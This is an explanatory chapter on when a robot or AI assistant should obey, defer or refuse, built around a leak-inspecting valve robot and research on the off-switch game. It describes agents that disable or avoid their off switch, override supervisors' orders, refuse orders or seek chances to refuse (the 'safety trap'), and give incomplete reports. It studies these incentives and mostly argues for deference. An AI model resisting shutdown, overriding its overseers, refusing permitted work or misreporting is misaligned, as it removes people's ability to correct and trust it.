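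The supervisor could go through cases like these with the robot's operators before it enters, and agree on a rule for each:

| When the link drops | Agreed action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the valves | Keep going and keep trying the radio | Driving there commits the robot to nothing |
| At the valves, 80% sure | Wait one minute, then close the likelier valve | Interference may pass, but the leak continues |
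| In a doorway or narrow corridor | Move aside before waiting | Someone may need to get out |
| Battery only just enough to return | Drive back to the last place with a signal | A stranded robot can neither help nor report |
| About to cut the power | Do not do it without a new order | The missing worker may be behind an electric door |

The second rule allows a one-in-five chance of serious damage. The supervisor may prefer to forbid that risk and send a crew instead, but she should decide at the gate, while the robot can still receive her instructions.

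She also needs to know when the rules have taken effect. The robot and her console could exchange a signal every few seconds and each start a clock when the signals stop. She would then know that the robot will close the likelier valve after a minute, and could keep her crew away from that pipe. When the link comes back, orders she sent during the gap may arrive after the robot has acted. The robot should first report what it has done, and ask her to confirm any old order before carrying it out.

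## When the supervisor's order and the inferred goal disagree

Sometimes the supervisor gives a clear order over a working radio link, and it still conflicts with everything the robot has learned about her goal. Suppose she has steered the valve robot round every wet patch for half an hour, then orders it through one. A colleague may have told her that this patch is only water, or she may have missed the patch because she was looking at another screen. If the robot always obeys, it carries out her mistaken orders too, but if it follows its own estimate of her goal, it may override an order that was right.

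### When departing from orders helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017) compared a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of the person's goal, then does whatever seems best for that goal. They prove that if the second robot's model of the person is correct, an ideal version of it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and does better if the person sometimes gives a wrong order. It can do better because each order reflects the person's judgement at one moment, while the robot's estimate of the goal draws on all the person's orders so far.

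The robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying. In the long run, it obeys the supervisor only when her order is best. It has more to gain from disobeying someone who makes many mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the supervisor cares about. Suppose she gives 100 orders at junctions over several missions. At 90 junctions she wants the shortest route, but she orders the wrong one by accident at 5 of them. At the other 10 she correctly orders a longer route, because the shortest one crosses solvent.

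| Robot | Wrong turns |
|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 5 |
| Follows its estimate and has a feature for solvent | 0 |
| Follows its estimate but has no feature for solvent | 10 |

The last robot corrects her 5 slips, but it also overrides 10 good orders and drives through solvent each time.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. More experience does not make up for a missing feature. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a robot with an incomplete model of someone's preferences keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

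They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it estimates the goal from that order alone and works out whether it would have chosen the same action. If its features are adequate, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. But it can only detect a missing feature that affects the first ten orders. If the valve robot's first ten orders all concern dry corridors, it will pass the check and then override her order when it first encounters a patch of solvent.

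Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err towards obedience for now. That still seems right for hazardous work, where designers are especially likely to have left something out or to be wrong about the task.

### The off-switch game

An order to stop is a special case, because a robot that ignores it may remove the person's last chance to correct a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot designed to serve a person would let her switch it off. The robot can act without consulting her, propose an action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off.

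Suppose the valve robot finds a smouldering storeroom that contains paper records, and plans to flood it with water. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the supervisor would mainly want the fire out, which makes the plan worth +10, and 0.4 that the records matter more to her, which makes it worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting a faultless supervisor decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she approves the plan only if it is good.

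The robot should defer to the supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor rejects a good plan with probability e and approves a bad one with the same probability, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 6 − 14e. This falls below 0 once e passes about 43%, and the robot would then switch itself off.

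The more confident the robot is in its plan, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate before it stops deferring:

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless supervisor | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any above 0% | Acts |

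The robot's choice also depends on the value of switching off. If the fire would spread while the robot did nothing, at a loss of 5 points, deferring would be worth 4 − 15e in the original case. Once e passed 40%, the robot would flood the storeroom without permission instead of stopping. A hazardous setting can therefore lead a robot to override its supervisor when it would otherwise have given up, even if its estimate of her goal is unchanged.

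If the robot's uncertainty about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², there is a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here, s is how steeply her chance of approving the plan rises with its true value, and c is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions match what she wants.

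A robot is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible to secure its deference, because it would then propose poor plans. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

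### An agent that is sure of its objective

The last row of the table underlies a well-known objection to this approach. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. If a robot defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what people want. It may also resist before then. Suppose the supervisor errs 10% of the time, so that deferring about the storeroom is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6 points. If the robot could disable its off switch and search her old messages until it knew whether she cared about the records, it would expect 6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create this incentive.

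People want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot has learned the wrong thing, since a robot that has correctly learned what its supervisor wants does no harm by acting on it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a game in which a programming mistake gives the robot a reward function with the wrong sign 10% of the time. In half of those cases the faulty robot ignores an order to shut down and loses 50 points. The resulting average loss of 2.5 points per game is enough to make the game a losing one whatever orders the human gives.

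Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now score an average of 0.9 points, because she can stop the faulty robot before it does harm. But if the robot can take a path on which nobody can press the button, it takes that path and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't solve this either. A large reward makes it shut down when it should be working, while a reward that exactly compensates it for shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit.

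Another reply is to make deference a separate part of the robot's objective. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utility functions is enough to guarantee that an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes these utilities as lexicographic, meaning strictly ordered by priority, and notes that the guarantee does not depend on uncertainty about what people want. This answers the objection more directly than the first reply does, but engineers would still have to implement the priority correctly in a real robot, and the robot would also defer to bad orders.

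The off-switch argument can fail even when a robot is far from certain. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If the chance that it doesn't is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth notes that Rob might still be willing to listen to Alice, then book the hotel whatever she answered. Whether Rob defers depends on the probabilities he starts with, and these may be as hard to specify correctly as a reward function.

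*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Even then, uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. During a one-hour task, the valve robot is unlikely to learn everything about its supervisor. It is much more likely to become overconfident because its model is wrong, like the robot that was 96% sure she was avoiding a damaged ceiling when she was avoiding solvent. Designers should therefore make sure its stop button works even when its estimate of her goal is badly wrong.

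### Why supervisors give wrong orders

The formula 6 − 14e treats the supervisor's errors as random and equally likely in both directions. But in hazardous work, errors often have causes that make them more frequent when her judgement matters most.

One cause is divided attention. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Gartenberg and colleagues in which people who controlled several drones at once often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted, partly because they were also doing other tasks, such as positioning a drone to take a photograph. The supervisor in the underground contest similarly missed three objects that had appeared on the screen. In such cases the order was reasonable when the person gave it, and the mistake was failing to change it later.

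Stress can make people fixate on one part of a problem or stick with their first plan. It also makes their error rate hard to predict. If the safety officer made mistakes 5% of the time in calm training exercises, a robot that assumes the same rate in a real emergency will trust her too much.

Misplaced trust in automation can make a supervisor's approval uninformative. Suppose the robot's plans have been good all morning, and the supervisor now approves everything it proposes. In the storeroom case she is wrong 40% of the time, which is below the 43% limit, but all her errors are approvals of bad plans. Deferring to her is therefore worth 6 − 8 = −2, the same as acting without asking. A robot could detect this by checking how often she rejects plans, though a low rejection rate might also mean that its plans are good.

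A supervisor can also judge perfectly and still be wrong because the robot knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

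| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without describing the code, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which earns the pair (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human makes no mistakes and has the same goals.

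Telling her which code it has would remove the problem, because she would approve only the two good combinations and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational human. Partial communication is less reliable and can make the best agent defer less than it would with no communication.

The case for obedience therefore depends heavily on complete reports, and an omission could be fatal in the plant. Suppose a jammed door stops the robot from seeing half of the locker room, and the robot reports only that it searched the room and found nobody. The supervisor sends it to the valve. Her order is sensible given the report, but wrong, and the robot should not treat it as evidence that she has stopped caring about the worker. Every search report should include a field for what the robot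 could not reach or see. If the robot leaves that field empty, it is claiming that it searched everything, and the supervisor can check that claim.

### Agents built to refuse

Some researchers build agents that decline certain orders. The usual model is a guide dog, which refuses to step into the road if a car is coming, even when its handler tells it to go.

R-HTN is a program for agents that plan as they go. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a method that breaks a task such as "reach the green square" into smaller tasks until each is a single action. The designer also supplies a list of directives, such as "stay out of restricted zones". Before each action, the program checks whether the current situation violates any directive, then checks the situation it predicts will follow the action. If it finds a violation in either, the agent does not carry out the action as planned.

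Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared three agents. The compliant agent ignored the directives. The nonadaptive agent stopped when it was about to violate one and waited for a new order. The adaptive agent took the permitted move that brought it closest to its destination.

In the main test, a simulated user sent five drones to different places on a 20-by-20 grid with ten restricted zones. In most settings the zones moved at random during the flight, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 runs for each setting.

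| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

In a second test, three versions of a game character had to collect gold and avoid monsters. The compliant version died in more than half of its runs, while the other two never died. The adaptive version collected the most gold, although it abandoned an assigned location if a monster was standing on it.

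These results show that an agent can usually respect a safety rule and still do what the user wanted, which is much more useful than stopping. But the tests strongly favoured disobeying the user. Each drone started with 38 energy points, and each move into, within or out of a restricted zone used 20, so a drone that entered a zone could get no further than its edge. The directives were also always right. No run included a user who had a good reason to send a drone through a zone, so the tests could not measure the harm done by wrongly refusing an order.

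The program also looks only one move ahead, so it might enter a corridor too narrow to turn round in. If two directives conflict, it picks one arbitrarily. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave for future work the case of a drone that must cross a restricted zone to avoid a crash.

Rewarding an agent for refusing harmful orders can also lead it to seek chances to refuse. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model a guide that earns 1 point each time it blocks a harmful order, loses 1 for blocking a harmless one, and earns nothing for reaching the destination. Such a guide may prefer what they call a safety trap, a set of situations from which the person can never reach the goal but can keep giving harmful orders for the guide to block. They argue that the pair will still reach the goal if a safe route exists and the person keeps asking for steps that lead there. Their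 argument assumes that the guide always knows which steps are harmful and that the dangers don't change. A designer could avoid the incentive by penalising harm instead of rewarding each refusal.

A robot can try to resolve the conflict before refusing the order. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) describes a process in which the agent works out the plan behind an order, checks it against standing goals such as keeping people safe, and looks for a way to settle any conflict. The agent can suggest another plan or ask for clarification, and it overrides the order only if necessary. Conflicts are easier to settle when the agent spots them early. For example, a guide robot that knows a route ends at a dangerous crossing can suggest a different street several turns before reaching the crossing.

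### Who gets the last word

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that refuses an order must give its reasons, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals but not others. Their categories apply to the plant as follows:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The door is welded shut |
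| It endangers the user | Yes | She calls the contaminated robot to the gate, where she is standing |
| It endangers others | No | She orders it to vent gas towards the crew |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency | She sends it into a fire to look for the worker |
| It breaks a law or an ethical or social norm | Yes | She tells it to break into a private office |
| The robot has more useful work to do | In an emergency | She wants a photograph while it is on its way to the valve |

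To overrule a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and must accept liability for the result. The machine should therefore tell her what she would be taking responsibility for.

The rule about danger to others is reasonable if the robot is right about the danger. Suppose the robot refuses to seal a fire door because it believes the missing worker is on the other side, but he has just phoned the supervisor from home. She shouldn't have to accept that refusal. If she can correct the robot's information, it will have no reason to refuse, and she won't need a general power to endanger people.

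Accountability is one of the main arguments for deference. A safety officer can answer for her orders only if the robot carries them out or promptly tells her it hasn't. If it silently replaces them with what it thinks she wanted, investigators may be unable to identify anyone who decided on an action that proved fatal. Other people also rely on her orders. If she tells her crew the robot has stopped, they may walk into its path.

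Disagreement is also a sign that the robot may be wrong. Suppose there are two options, the robot picks the right one 95% of the time and the supervisor 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree in 14 cases out of 100, with the robot right in 9.5 of those and the supervisor in 4.5. So the robot is wrong in about a third of their disagreements, although it is wrong only 5% of the time overall. It should obey the supervisor if wrongly overriding her does more than about twice as much harm as wrongly obeying her.

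But a robot's obedience is not enough to give its supervisor meaningful human control, a term best known from the debate about autonomous weapons. Such control requires that her judgement actually determine what the robot does, so she must understand the situation, have time to think and be able to change the outcome. A supervisor who approves every plan, or who has two seconds to judge a frozen picture, lacks this control even if the robot obeys her perfectly, though she would probably still be blamed. Designers who rely on deference therefore have to give her good reports and a manageable number of decisions, since too many requests would overload her, as they did Waymo's staff.

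A sensible default for the valve robot is to immediately obey any order to stop, moving clear of a doorway if necessary, and to explain any disagreement afterwards. If the supervisor orders something irreversible that conflicts with the robot's estimate of her goal, the robot should pause and check with her. The leak loses 4 points a minute, so a 15-second check loses only 1 point.

When the robot checks an order with the supervisor, it should say why. "Are you sure?" is enough if she pressed the wrong button, but if she has missed the wet patch, she will just say yes. "There's liquid across the corridor, and you've avoided it every time so far" tells her what she may have missed. If she replies that it is only water, the robot can drive through. It should also record her answer so that it does not stop to ask her again at the next puddle from the same sprinkler.
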